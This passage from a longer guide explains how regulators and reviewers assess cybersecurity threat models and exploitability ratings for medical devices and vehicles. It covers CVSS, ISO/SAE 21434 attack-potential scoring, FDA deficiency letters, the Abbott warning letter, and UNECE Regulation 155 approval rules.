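Manufacturers can easily misuse the score. Four of the factors the FDA lists describe how hard an attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Three others describe damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company that uses the whole score as its exploitability rating counts this damage twice, because it counts it again under severity. A privacy loss that the FDA does not treat as patient harm may also raise the score. The FDA tells manufacturers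 to consider the weighting of each factor carefully, so a reviewer needs to see how each factor was rated as well as the total.

### Adapting CVSS to hospitals

CVSS was made for office computer systems and does not prompt an analyst to think about patients. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), written for MITRE under an FDA contract, addresses this by turning each CVSS factor into a series of questions with medical examples.

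To rate the attacker's position, the analyst first asks whether the attack can use a network or other communication protocol. If it uses an internet-type protocol, the analyst rates it "network", the most exposed category. If it uses another wireless protocol, the analyst asks whether the range is about ten feet or less. The rating is "local" for a short range and "adjacent", which is more exposed, for a longer or unknown range. If the attack uses no communication protocol, the analyst asks whether the attacker must touch the device.

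A hospital pump on Wi-Fi is in the "network" category, and the analyst may not lower its score by citing a firewall. When an answer is unknown, the rubric assigns the worst value, which gives the manufacturer a reason to find out.

The rubric treats Bluetooth Low Energy as a short-range connection, but an attacker with a directional antenna may reach a device from farther away, so the manufacturer should explain how it established the range. The rubric also scores each vulnerability in isolation. If an attacker breaks in remotely through one flaw and then uses a second to take full control, the second counts as "local". Both flaws could have moderate scores even though together they let a stranger control the pump, so a reviewer should look for a rating of the whole attack path.

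The FDA has qualified the rubric as a development tool, but the agency's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* limits that qualification to evaluating vulnerabilities for time-sensitive disclosures after a device is on the market. A manufacturer can still use the rubric in a premarket submission, but it should explain why the rubric suits that purpose and should not cite the FDA's qualification as the reason.

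### The attack-potential method

The most detailed of the three rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 is based on attack potential, the effort an attacker needs, and comes from an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Engineers rate five factors and add up the points. These are the example values from Annex G of the 2021 standard, as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

| Factor | Levels and points |
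|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness and develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
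| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A higher total means the attack is harder and therefore less feasible. Feasibility is high for a total of 0–13, medium for 14–19, low for 20–24, and very low for 25 or more.

The attack-vector method rates an attack only by the attacker's position. An attack over a network is rated high, one from an adjacent network is medium, one that needs local access is low, and one that needs physical access is very low.

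The CVSS-based method multiplies numerical weights for four factors:

*E* = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Breier and Hou calculate that the highest possible result is 3.89 for a network attack but only 0.91 for a physical one. A result of 1.05 or less counts as very low, so every physical attack is rated very low.

### A telematics unit before and after an exploit is published

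A telematics unit is the computer that connects a car to the mobile phone network. Suppose one has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over remotely and send commands to the steering. The attacker can buy a used unit from a scrapyard and study it at home, so the window of opportunity is unlimited (0), and standard equipment is enough (0). The manufacturer estimates that the attack would take up to six months' work (17) by an expert (6) with restricted knowledge, such as a supplier's manual (3). The total is 26, so the attack's feasibility rating is very low.

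Then a researcher publishes a working exploit. A proficient attacker (3) can repeat the attack within a week (1), using public information (0). The total falls to 4 and the feasibility rating rises to high, although the car has not changed.

The possible impact is severe in both cases. According to Breier and Hou, the standard's sample risk matrix gives a severe impact a risk of 2 out of 5 when feasibility is very low and 5 when it is high. A manufacturer may instead use a formula, such as 1 + impact × feasibility. If severe impact counts as 2, very low feasibility as 0 and high feasibility as 2, the formula gives risks of 1 and 5. A reviewer should ask how the manufacturer calculated the number, because the same two ratings can give different risk values.

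### Which factor to challenge

A reviewer can find the weakest point in a rating by changing one factor at a time. Doing this for the telematics example with the sample matrix gives the following results. The value for low feasibility is from *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).

| Change to the manufacturer's estimate | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
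| None | 26 | Very low | 2 |
| The attacker needs only public information | 23 | Low | 3 |
| The attacker is proficient, not expert | 23 | Low | 3 |
| The attack takes up to a month, not up to six | 13 | High | 5 |

Elapsed time is the factor to challenge first, because its score jumps from 4 points to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. An engineer who expects this attack to take 30 days would rate its likelihood as high, while one who expects it to take 45 days would rate it as very low. Few people could justify such a precise estimate for an attack that nobody has tried.

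The reviewer should ask how the manufacturer estimated the attack time. If penetration testers took over the unit in three weeks, 17 points is too many. If nobody tried to take it over, the estimate is a guess, and the manufacturer should at least show what the rating would be with a shorter time.

The window of opportunity can matter almost as much. Breier and Hou consider an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip its check on new software, and it receives all four ratings depending on who carries it out and under what conditions. The first person to develop the attack, working on a spare unit, scores 27, or very low. Someone who repeats a published version on a spare unit scores 11, or high. A mechanic with the car in a workshop scores 15, or medium, and a stranger who would have to remove the part and put it back unnoticed scores 21, or low. The point values are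 the researchers' own estimates based on published attacks, so they show how sensitive the scale is but not which rating is right.

Breier and Hou recommend rating the attacker with the easiest access who could still cause the harm. If a whole fleet shares a key, that attacker is someone with a unit from a scrapyard. They also treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from a purchased unit. This would remove the three points that the telematics manufacturer claimed for restricted knowledge.

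### Giving the rating an expiry condition

The manufacturer's first rating of the telematics unit may have been accurate at the time, but the manufacturer would be wrong to keep relying on 26 points after the exploit appeared.

Breier and Hou would avoid this for hardware attacks by rating how feasible the attack is for someone repeating a known method, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires fresh research. They note that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attack methods time to spread. Under this rule, the telematics unit's feasibility rating would be high from the start. The rule is close to the FDA's worst-case route and has the same drawback. All four hardware attacks that Breier and Hou compare are rated high for someone repeating them on a spare unit, so the rating no longer helps a manufacturer decide which to address first.

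A less drastic solution is to keep the original rating but state when it expires. For example, the entry in the file might read, "Very low until someone publishes an attack on this modem or a related model, and no later than October 2028." Breier and Hou list similar events that should reopen a decision about a hardware attack, including a published attack on a component family, changes to the architecture or to the kinds of attacker considered, and new keys or security decisions in the design.

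The date is a precaution against changes that nobody announces. Time and expertise account for 23 of the telematics unit's 26 points. Tools that search for flaws automatically, including AI systems, could reduce both without anyone publishing an exploit for this unit, so a manufacturer that waited only for a publication would miss the change.

An expiry condition does not fully satisfy the FDA's second route, under which a rating should be reasonable throughout the device's life. A device maker would also need to show how it would control the risk after the original rating expired.

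ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which Breier and Hou described in October 2026 as "under publication", may give vehicle assessors a clearer standard. It introduces targeted attack feasibility, the highest feasibility rating an attack should have once controls are in place. If the target for the telematics unit were "low or below", an assessor could check whether the controls achieved it. But the target would depend on the same uncertain estimates of time and access, so it would need an expiry condition too.

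### How far assessors agree

Two assessors can disagree because they use different methods, even if they agree about the attack. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, report that companies commonly use HEAVENS, another automotive method, which leaves out elapsed time. They also print a different time scale for the attack-potential method and attribute it to ISO/SAE 21434. On their scale, up to six months scores only 4 points. The choice of method and scale makes a large difference to the telematics unit:

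| Method | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential, with Breier and Hou's time scale | 26, very low | 4, high |
| Attack potential, with Röttgermann and colleagues' time scale | 13, high | 3, high |
| HEAVENS, converted as Röttgermann and colleagues propose | 3, high | 1, high |
| Attack vector | Network, high | Network, high |

Only the rating in the first line changes when the exploit is published. The others stay high throughout, which is safer in this example but means the manufacturer cannot tell from them that the danger has grown. The CVSS-based method has a similar limitation, because its four factors do not include whether an exploit is public. An assessor should ask for the scoring table, since a statement that the company "used attack potential" is consistent with a score of either 26 or 13.

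Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with attack potential across all 256 combinations of the four factors that the methods share. The ratings matched in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. However, the researchers calculated elapsed time as half the sum of the other four factors, which would give the telematics unit 4.5 points instead of 17. They therefore could not find disagreements about attacks that are slow to develop but otherwise easy, the kind most affected by publication.

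People also disagree when they use the same method. FDA's evidence on the MITRE rubric includes a comparison of CVSS ratings for medical device vulnerabilities from two US sources, the National Vulnerability Database and the government's industrial control systems response team. About 37% of the ratings were identical on every factor, and about 40% differed on two or more. The two sources agreed on the attacker's position in 82% of cases, on privileges in 80% and on complexity in 76%. They agreed least often on the damage to confidentiality, in 66% of cases.

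The rubric seemed to help. On three occasions in MITRE's pilot studies, two teams at the same manufacturer independently scored the same vulnerability. The FDA reports that they differed on one factor each time but always reached the same overall severity level. Three cases are very few, though, and a manufacturer and a regulator would probably agree less often than two teams that share an employer and know the product.

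*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports a larger test on a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people answered detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity from their answers. The calculated level matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. The participants had practiced on two examples, and the threats did not involve cars or medical devices. Still, the result suggests that assessors agree more when they answer specific questions than when they choose an overall rating.

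Evidence on the attack-potential method is less encouraging. Breier and Hou cite an industry critique by Greiner and colleagues, who report that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. Even if two assessors agreed on a rating, it could still be wrong, because they might share the same mistaken belief about how long an attack takes. A reviewer can check the reasons for each score, which makes them more useful than the score itself.

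### Whether motive should count

Exploitability measures how hard an attack is, not whether anyone would want to carry it out. Critics can fairly object that it therefore cannot rank threats by expected harm, which depends on the chance that someone tries, the chance that they succeed, and the damage if they do. For example, an attacker might lock all of a hospital's pumps and demand a ransom, or secretly change the dose of a single stranger. Even if the two attacks were equally easy, criminals would probably attempt the first far more often because they could make money from it.

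Attack potential originally took account of the attacker's motivation. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes a definition from a related international standard that refers to an attacker's "expertise, resources and motivation". The five factors in ISO/SAE 21434 do not include motivation.

Leaving motive out of the rating makes sense because a manufacturer cannot observe the motives of potential attackers, and those motives can change overnight, for instance if a politician starts using the device. If motive could lower a rating, manufacturers would also have an easy excuse for skipping a control, since almost any company can claim that nobody would want to attack its product. And attackers can harm patients without intending to, as when WannaCry, which was designed to extort money, hit medical devices.

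The objection is still right that exploitability and severity alone are a poor guide to which of two risks to address first. Considering attackers' motives can help with that choice, and can also reveal attackers whom engineers have overlooked. Breier and Hou point out, for example, that a car's owner may want to defeat its speed limiter or alter its odometer, and has unlimited time alone with the vehicle.

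They also rate whether a successful attack on one unit would help with attacks on others, which a reviewer can check more easily than motive. A key shared by 100,000 cars is a more attractive target than a key that opens only one, whoever the attacker is. A reviewer could reasonably let a manufacturer use motive to raise a threat's priority, but refuse any argument that a threat needs no control because nobody would bother to attack.

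## The faults reviewers find most often

The FDA reports deficiencies to the manufacturer and does not publish them, so outsiders cannot count how often each fault occurs. Its staff sometimes describe common problems in talks, as Hazelett did when he warned about companies that consider their device in isolation. The agency publishes warning letters, but these usually follow inspections of a company rather than reviews of a new product. Many of the detailed accounts come from businesses that sell help with submissions.

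Blue Goat Cyber reports that most cybersecurity deficiency letters contain three to twelve findings and that a handful of issues account for most findings. It does not state how many letters it counted, and the same page advertises a service for answering them. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Deficiencies* (2026) ranks twelve faults by frequency and severity but gives no figures. It draws partly on Blue Goat Cyber, so their agreement adds little evidence. The guide also warns that the FDA may refuse to accept a submission at intake, but the agency no longer expects eSTAR submissions to go through that check.

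Even a complete set of letters would not include threats that both the manufacturer and the reviewer missed. The faults below are therefore the ones a reviewer is likely to notice, which may not be the ones that most endanger patients.

### Parts of the system that nobody analyzed

Sometimes a manufacturer shows an interface in its architecture views but lists no threats to it. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Deficiency* paraphrases a typical reviewer request for an analysis of every interface, including the service port and the channel that sends data to the cloud. In the fictional infusion pump's file, the global view might show the USB port while the threat model doesn't mention it.

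The firm gives two believable causes. A single engineer may write the threat model early and never update it as the design changes, or the team may leave out service and debug ports because patients never use them. The team can fix the model by rebuilding its list of threats from the current diagrams, with an entry for every interface and trust boundary and a reason wherever they decide a threat does not apply.

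Blue Goat Cyber also claims that reviewers sample a threat model instead of reading all of it. According to the firm, they pick three interfaces, typically the wireless link, a service or debug port, and the update channel, and search the document for each. The firm offers no evidence for this, but a manufacturer can easily run the same check before submitting.

Reviewers can easily spot a missing multi-patient view because the FDA asks for it by name. Adding a diagram fixes the omission only if the engineers also rate and control the attacks that could reach many devices at once.

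A manufacturer may describe its update mechanism without showing that the whole process works. MedDeviceGuide recommends testing the signature check and the ways an installation can fail, such as a power cut, a corrupted file or a mismatched version. If the submission documents only a successful update, the reviewer has no evidence of how the device handles these failures.

### Threats with no control or test

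Another common complaint, as Blue Goat Cyber paraphrases it, is that the reviewer cannot see how the threats led to the controls. The file has a table of threats and a table of controls, but nothing connects them. Linking each threat to a control and a test would fix this, provided that the test exercises that control.

The firm says a threat model with 40 well-traced threats "almost always clears", while one with 200 generic entries and no traceability almost always draws a deficiency. It gives no data for either claim. Traced threats are easier for a reviewer to check, but tracing doesn't show whether any are missing, so a company could leave out its hardest threats and still trace every threat it lists.

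The software bill of materials can also lack links to the rest of the file. It might list a library that its supplier no longer supports and that is missing from the threat model. MedDeviceGuide suggests linking each component to the threats that could exploit it, the company's process for monitoring it for new flaws, and its support plan. The site also says that reviewers compare these lists with public vulnerability databases. If so, they could quickly find a known flaw that is missing from the risk assessment.

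A penetration test may cover the wrong version of the product. Suppose testers attack version 2.1 of the pump's software, and the manufacturer later submits version 3.0 with a new wireless module. The test report contains no evidence about that module. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the version numbers in the report and the submission. MedDeviceGuide recommends testing a final version equivalent to the production model. If the software changes afterwards, the manufacturer should repeat the affected tests or explain why the change could not alter the results.

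The site lists other weaknesses in these reports, including tests that cover only a web interface or use only automated scans. According to the site, the FDA objects to unresolved findings with no recorded justification, even when the testers labelled them low or medium risk.

### Assumptions and ratings with nothing behind them

Some threat models rule out a threat with a convenient assumption instead of engineering work. MedDeviceGuide's example is a manufacturer that calls its device "air-gapped", meaning cut off from every network, although it has USB ports and a technician could carry malware to it on a memory stick. The manufacturer should add a control that works even if the assumption is false, or explain what other measure limits the harm and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

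Assumptions the engineers never wrote down are harder to find, because the only sign of them may be a threat missing from the model. If a pump's threat model includes no attack by a hospital employee, the engineers may have assumed that all staff are trustworthy. The reviewer can ask what they assumed, and the manufacturer can defend the assumption or analyze the threat.

Reviewers can usually tell from the column headings when a manufacturer has used probability in place of exploitability. The manufacturer has copied its safety template into the security assessment, including a column for "probability of occurrence". MedDeviceGuide says the FDA "explicitly prohibits" this. That overstates a nonbinding recommendation, but a company that kept the column would have to defend numbers that the FDA considers impossible to calculate. To fix the fault, the engineers have to rate each attack again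 by how difficult it is, not just rename the column. MedDeviceGuide's list of factors for this rating includes the impact of the attack, which risks counting impact twice, as a full CVSS score does.

A rating can also use the right scale but lack a reason. A reviewer can't check an entry that reads only "exploitability: low", but can look up and challenge the evidence in one that reads "low, because three testers with the service manual failed to extract the key in four weeks".

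MedDeviceGuide reports a view from Intertek, a testing and certification company, that submissions fail because manufacturers treat cybersecurity as documentation, and rarely because controls are absent. This may be partly true, but consultants who repair documents will naturally see many faulty ones.

### How the FDA wants a deficiency written

The FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022) explains how reviewers should write their objections. The Least Burdensome Provisions, which Congress added to device law in 1997 and has since amended, allow the FDA to request only the minimum information it needs for its decision. They do not lower the standard a device must meet.

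A deficiency should have four elements:

- What the manufacturer submitted, with a section, page or table reference where appropriate.
- The specific problem with it, or what is missing.
- The basis for the objection, meaning how the problem affects the FDA's decision, with a reference to a rule, final guidance or recognized standard where one applies.
- An explicit request for what would settle the matter, and other ways of settling it if there are any.

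The third element restrains reviewers most. In an agreement with industry tied to the user fees, the FDA promised that its letters would state the basis for each deficiency. Under the guidance, reviewers should explain how a deficiency affects the decision even when they can cite a document. A reviewer who objects that a submission lacks the multi-patient view recommended in the cybersecurity guidance should therefore also explain that, without one, the FDA cannot tell whether a single attack could stop every pump on a ward.

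The guidance also separates major deficiencies, which will prevent a favorable decision unless the manufacturer resolves them, from minor ones, which are straightforward to resolve but still need an answer. Reviewers may add suggestions, which the manufacturer can ignore. Before a letter goes out, a supervisor checks that each deficiency is relevant to the decision and has all four elements. The letter should list the most significant deficiencies first.

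The FDA includes eight worked examples, none about cybersecurity. In one, a company wants to sell bone cement for patients with osteoporosis but has tested it only in healthy bone. The FDA asks the company to either test the cement in porous bone or stop claiming that use, and the company drops the claim. A device maker could sometimes answer a security deficiency the same way, by removing a wireless feature that it cannot show to be safe.

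The minimum-information rule works well when a single test is missing, but is harder to apply when the reviewer suspects the manufacturer's whole method is poor. If the threat model omits the pump's USB port, the smallest request would be an analysis of that port. But a team that overlooked one interface may have overlooked others, and the reviewer might reasonably ask how the team checked that its list of interfaces was complete. A supervisor would have to judge whether that question is necessary for the decision.

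### A fictional deficiency

The mismatched test report in the fictional pump's file, P31, suits this form. An FDA reviewer might write:

> Your traceability table identifies a threat (T14) in which an attacker who controls the drug-library server sends the pumps a library with higher dose limits. You state that the pump will reject any library without a pharmacist's valid signature (control C9), and you cite test report P31. Report P31 describes an attempt to connect a server with an invalid certificate. It does not show what the pump does when the genuine server sends a library with a missing or invalid signature. If C9 fails, an attacker could raise the dose limits on all 300 pumps, and a pump could then accept an overdose without warning the nurse. You rated the remaining risk as acceptable on the basis that C9 works. Without evidence of this, we cannot determine that your device is substantially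 equivalent to the predicate. In its February 2026 guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, FDA recommends testing that controls are effective against the threats identified. Please provide results showing how the pump responds to an unsigned library, a library altered after signing, one signed with the wrong key, and a genuine but outdated one. Please state which software version you tested. If you have already done these tests, you may instead identify the report and explain how it applies to the submitted version.

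The "predicate" is the device already on the market to which the manufacturer compares its own. The reviewer does not ask for a new threat model, because the manufacturer identified the threat correctly in the existing one. If the reviewer had written only that the threat model was inadequate, the manufacturer might have added 50 pages and still not tested the signature.

FDA lets manufacturers respond by supplying what the reviewer requested, explaining why the issue does not affect the decision, or offering different information that resolves it. For instance, the pump's manufacturer might argue that a separate circuit prevents dangerous doses whatever the library allows, and supply the tests of that circuit.

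In one of the FDA's examples, a company answers with tests of its earlier device, because none of the changes since then affected the result. This argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because an unchanged product can become easier to attack.

### The warning letter to Abbott

Several of these faults appear in a public case about implanted heart devices. From 7 to 17 February 2017, FDA investigators inspected a plant in Sylmar, California, that made implantable defibrillators and Merlin@home, a monitor for patients' homes. The plant belonged to the former St Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott. FDA then sent a warning letter dated 12 April, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017). It was enforcing the quality rules of the time, because section 524B did not yet exist.

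The company had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated 2 April 2014. It updated one of its own risk assessments seven weeks later and another after a year. According to the FDA, the company failed to incorporate the outside findings accurately into its risk ratings, so its documents showed the risks after mitigation as "acceptable, when, according to the report, several risks were not adequately controlled".

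A reviewer who saw only the company's risk assessments would have found acceptable ratings. Comparing them with the outside report revealed the fault, which is a good reason for the FDA to ask for original third-party test reports, as it now does. The letter does not establish that outside assessors are always right. A manufacturer that disagreed with them could presumably have recorded its reasons and defended its own rating.

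The outside assessors had also identified an exploitable hazard in the defibrillators, a universal unlock code written permanently into the design. The company had listed the code as a risk control because it allowed communication with a device in an emergency. Its own procedures required it to check whether controls introduced new hazards, but it never listed the code as a hazard. The FDA found that the company therefore did not properly estimate the risk. A threat model has to consider who else could use such a code, and engineers can avoid this mistake by treating every control as a possible target.

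Another finding was that a test covered only half of a requirement. Merlin@home was supposed to open its network ports only to authorized interfaces. The company tested that the ports opened for an authorized interface but did not test that they stayed closed to an unauthorized one. A traceability table could still have listed a passed test for this requirement.

The company had also acted in the wrong order when it responded to a later outside report, dated 25 August 2016. It revised the Merlin@home risk assessment and finished releasing new software by 9 January 2017, but did not approve the formal request for corrective action until 7 February, the day the inspection began. The FDA objected that the company had not confirmed that the root cause had been fully investigated, that the fix worked, or that it did not harm the device. A quick fix may be right for patients, but the same kind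 of flaw could appear again if the root cause is not investigated.

The FDA could not yet judge Abbott's reply on the risk assessments, the unlock code or the port tests, because the company had sent summaries and dates without evidence that it had made the corrections. The FDA found the reply about the later report inadequate. In the letter, the agency threatened seizure, an injunction or fines if Abbott did not act promptly, and said it would not approve related high-risk devices until Abbott corrected the violations.

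The effect of the security findings is difficult to separate from that of the rest of the letter. Much of the letter concerned batteries that ran down early, a fault that Walker linked to two deaths in *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. In MD+DI's *FDA Takes Abbott to Task for ‘Hazardous Situation’*, a Wells Fargo analyst predicted that Abbott could resolve the issues in as little as nine to 12 months and that one new defibrillator would be slightly delayed. A year after the letter, on 17 April 2018, the FDA announced security updates for some of the company's implanted devices. *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that an outside research firm verified that the updates mitigated the vulnerabilities, but it does not attribute the updates to the warning letter.

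### What makes a vehicle maker fail

Unlike the FDA's guidance on deficiencies, the UN's interpretation document for Regulation 155 gives vehicle authorities a written list of faults that should lead to a failing mark. Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, built the list into its 2022 checklist. The UN has since amended the document, including a 2024 change for motorcycles and other category L vehicles, so manufacturers should check the current version.

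For several requirements, the checklist gives a list of statements. If any of them is true, the requirement is "unfulfilled". The statements are meant for the audit of the manufacturer's CSMS, so they describe how the company works in general, but the same faults would leave signs in the TARA for a particular car. The second and third columns below suggest what an assessor might look for and request.

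| Statement that fails the manufacturer | Possible sign in a TARA | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not base its risk assessment on clearly defined assumptions | The engineers rate an attack as hard without stating what access the attacker has | State each assumption and which ratings depend on it |
| The assessment is a "one-off" activity | It predates the car's current modem | Reassess the affected threats and name who will do it next time |
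| The company assesses vehicle types in isolation | Every attack starts in the car, and none starts at the company's servers | Add the external systems and trace attacks through them |
| The company takes mitigations from a catalogue without considering how they contribute to security | The mitigations are in the same order as Annex 5, with no attack path beside them | Show which attack each mitigation blocks and test that it does |

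The statement about catalogues is awkward because Regulation 155 supplies one. A manufacturer must implement the Annex 5 mitigations relevant to its risks, but it can fail if it applies them without thought. In practice, it has to show why each one helps. MedDeviceGuide describes the FDA's eight categories of controls as a de facto mandatory checklist, so a manufacturer could make the same mistake with them.

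Some of the other statements concern evidence. A manufacturer fails on testing if it accepts vendors' claims without question, or assumes that its cars are secure because nobody has found a problem. The company in the Abbott case had completed its risk assessments, but a manufacturer fails on risk management if it only requires projects to complete an assessment, whatever the assessment concludes.

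In Italy, auditors score each of the checklist's 14 CSMS requirements 2, 1 or 0, and a single 0 fails the manufacturer. Without a 0, an average of at least 1.7 is a pass, one from 1.4 up to 1.7 is a pass with reservations and leads to a further audit, and anything lower is a fail. A manufacturer could therefore score 1 on four requirements and still pass outright, but would fail if it scored 1 on nine. The ministry also lists statements that, if all true, may show that a requirement is fulfilled. A score of 1 presumably applies when no statement indicating failure is true but some of those indicating fulfilment are not yet true.

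Because a single 0 ends the application, a manufacturer can't make up for a missing risk assessment with excellent paperwork elsewhere. The rule also gives auditors a reason to avoid giving a 0. The ministry tells them what should count as unfulfilled, but they still have to decide when an assumption is clear enough.

The later assessment of the vehicle uses the same scores but has no middle result, so an average below 1.7 fails. But the checklist gives no failing statements for the "exhaustive" risk assessment. An assessor who finds that a car's TARA ignores the company's servers has to either argue that the TARA is not exhaustive or return to the CSMS and question the process that produced the TARA.

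## Holding, refusing and withdrawing approval

The FDA usually gives a manufacturer several chances to correct a weak threat model before refusing a device. A vehicle authority has less discretion, at least formally, because Regulation 155 lists faults for which it must refuse approval.

### The FDA's responses before sale

The FDA's main responses to a faulty submission, roughly from mildest to most severe, are these:

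| Response | What leads to it | What it means for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical screening hold | The form has wrong answers or irrelevant attachments | The review cannot go ahead until the manufacturer replaces the submission, within 180 days |
| Questions during the review | The reviewer finds faults that look quick to fix | The manufacturer answers while the review clock runs |
| Additional information request | The faults need more work | The clock stops, and the manufacturer has 180 days to answer every point |
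| "Not substantially equivalent" | The manufacturer's answers in a 510(k) review are inadequate | It cannot sell the device on the strength of that 510(k) |
| Refusal of premarket approval | The manufacturer fails to show that a high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective | It cannot sell the device |

A manufacturer that misses the 180-day limit drops out of the review without being refused, so a count of refusals would understate how often security problems keep a device off the market.

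A finding of "not substantially equivalent" applies only to the comparison with one older device, the predicate. The manufacturer can file a new 510(k) with better data, or use a route that needs no predicate, such as a De Novo request.

The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a new threat. The manufacturer could avoid this finding by adding and testing the encryption, or by showing that another control protects the alarms. Saying that the hospital's network is secure would probably not be enough, because the FDA recommends planning for a hostile network.

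The manufacturer might also object that its predicate has no encryption either. This objection is weak, even in a process built on comparison, because a threat can be newer than the predicate. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in common third-party components that raised safety concerns about many kinds of device. If an old device and a new one share such a component, they are equally exposed, and a reviewer who looked only for equivalence would let the flaw through. Section 524B should prevent this, because the manufacturer of a cyber device must provide reasonable assurance that the new device is secure, regardless of how secure the predicate was.

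Premarket approval does not depend on a predicate. If the FDA thinks it cannot approve an application, it can send a "not approvable" letter that describes the faults. The manufacturer may then amend the application, withdraw it, or treat the letter as a denial and ask for a formal review.

### The grace period of 2023

The FDA can also refuse to accept an incomplete submission, in which case it does not begin a substantive review. When section 524B was new, the FDA announced that until 1 October 2023 it would generally not refuse a submission solely because it lacked the information required by the section, and would instead work with the manufacturer during the review. It expected manufacturers to have had time to prepare by then, and said it might refuse such submissions from that date.

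The grace period applied to missing documents and did not oblige the FDA to clear an unsafe device. Its end had limited effect because the eSTAR form, which bypasses the refuse-to-accept check, became compulsory for most 510(k)s on the same day. Most manufacturers therefore went straight from leniency to a form they cannot submit incomplete. Refusal at intake probably matters most now for applications outside eSTAR, such as some premarket approval applications.

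### Sanctions after sale

The FDA can still act once a device is on the market if the manufacturer breaches its duty under section 524B(b)(2) to maintain secure processes and issue updates. Such a breach is a prohibited act, so a court can order the company to stop, and the law provides for fines and prosecution. Recalls and safety notices are also available.

The prohibition does not mention the other two documents that section 524B requires, the vulnerability plan and the software bill of materials. Suppose a pump maker files an excellent plan and then ignores a critical flaw for a year. The FDA would have to base its case on the missing update rather than on the company's failure to follow its plan. The threat model could be evidence in such a case because it would show whether the company knew how the flaw could affect a patient.

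The US government has also used the False Claims Act, a general law against defrauding the government, to pursue a company over insecure products. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025), Illumina sold federal agencies genomic sequencing systems with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that the company knowingly failed to build security into the design, installation and monitoring of its software, and gave its product security staff and systems too little support. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to follow standards from ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

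Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million but denied the allegations. In the settlement agreement, which the Justice Department published, Illumina did not admit liability and the government did not concede that its claims lacked a basis. No court ruled on the claims.

The government maintained that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred", according to Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*, a commentary by lawyers at Covington. The lawyers add that the absence of a breach should still affect whether the government can prove damages, and how large they are.

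The case is weak evidence of how the FDA will enforce section 524B. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention the section, which did not exist for most of the period the case covers, and the False Claims Act applies only when public money is involved. How the case began is more instructive. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director responsible for products already on the market, sued on the government's behalf and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. An employee can see that a security team is understaffed or that managers have ignored its warnings, which a reviewer with only the threat model would probably miss.

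### When a vehicle authority must refuse

Under UNECE's text of Regulation 155, an authority or its technical service must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not met one or more of the requirements for vehicles. Paragraph 5 names these failures in particular:

- The manufacturer did not do the exhaustive risk assessment, or left out risks tied to the threats in Annex 5.
- It did not protect the vehicle against risks that its own assessment identified, or its mitigations were not proportionate.
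- The vehicle has a dedicated environment for aftermarket software or data, and the manufacturer did not secure it properly.
- The manufacturer did not do enough testing before approval to show that its security measures work.

The authority must also refuse approval if it has not received enough information to assess the vehicle, so a carmaker cannot withhold a supplier's analysis of the braking computer and expect the assessor to assume the computer is safe.

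The authority has a duty to refuse approval, but words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "sufficient" give it discretion in deciding when that duty applies. Two authorities could read the same test report and disagree about whether the testing was sufficient, each applying the rule correctly as it understood it.

The authority can refuse approval if a manufacturer records a risk and leaves it untreated, but a manufacturer that never records the risk may avoid refusal unless the threat is in Annex 5 or the assessor thinks of it. This is another reason for an assessor to look for missing threats before checking what the manufacturer did about the listed ones.

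In Italy, the technical service first judges whether the company's CSMS is good enough to support the approval. If the CSMS needs changes, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili requires the service to suspend the application and notify both the manufacturer and the approval authority.

### Withdrawing a certificate

The authority that issued a CSMS certificate may check the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. In Italy, the ministry also audits certified companies at least every twelve months.

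A manufacturer that loses the certificate cannot obtain new approvals, but it does not automatically lose those it already holds. Under UNECE's text, the loss counts as a modification of each approval that relied on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw an approval if the vehicle no longer meets the conditions for it. The same applies if a certificate expires, so a manufacturer that renews late could lose approvals for its existing models.

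Leaving the authority room for judgement makes sense here. A car's encryption does not get weaker as soon as its maker fails an audit, but the owner depends on the maker to watch for new attacks and repair the flaws they exploit. The authority would have to decide how long a car could safely go without that support. It can consult the formal approval documents, which it must keep available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer must keep any other material the assessors inspected for at least as long.

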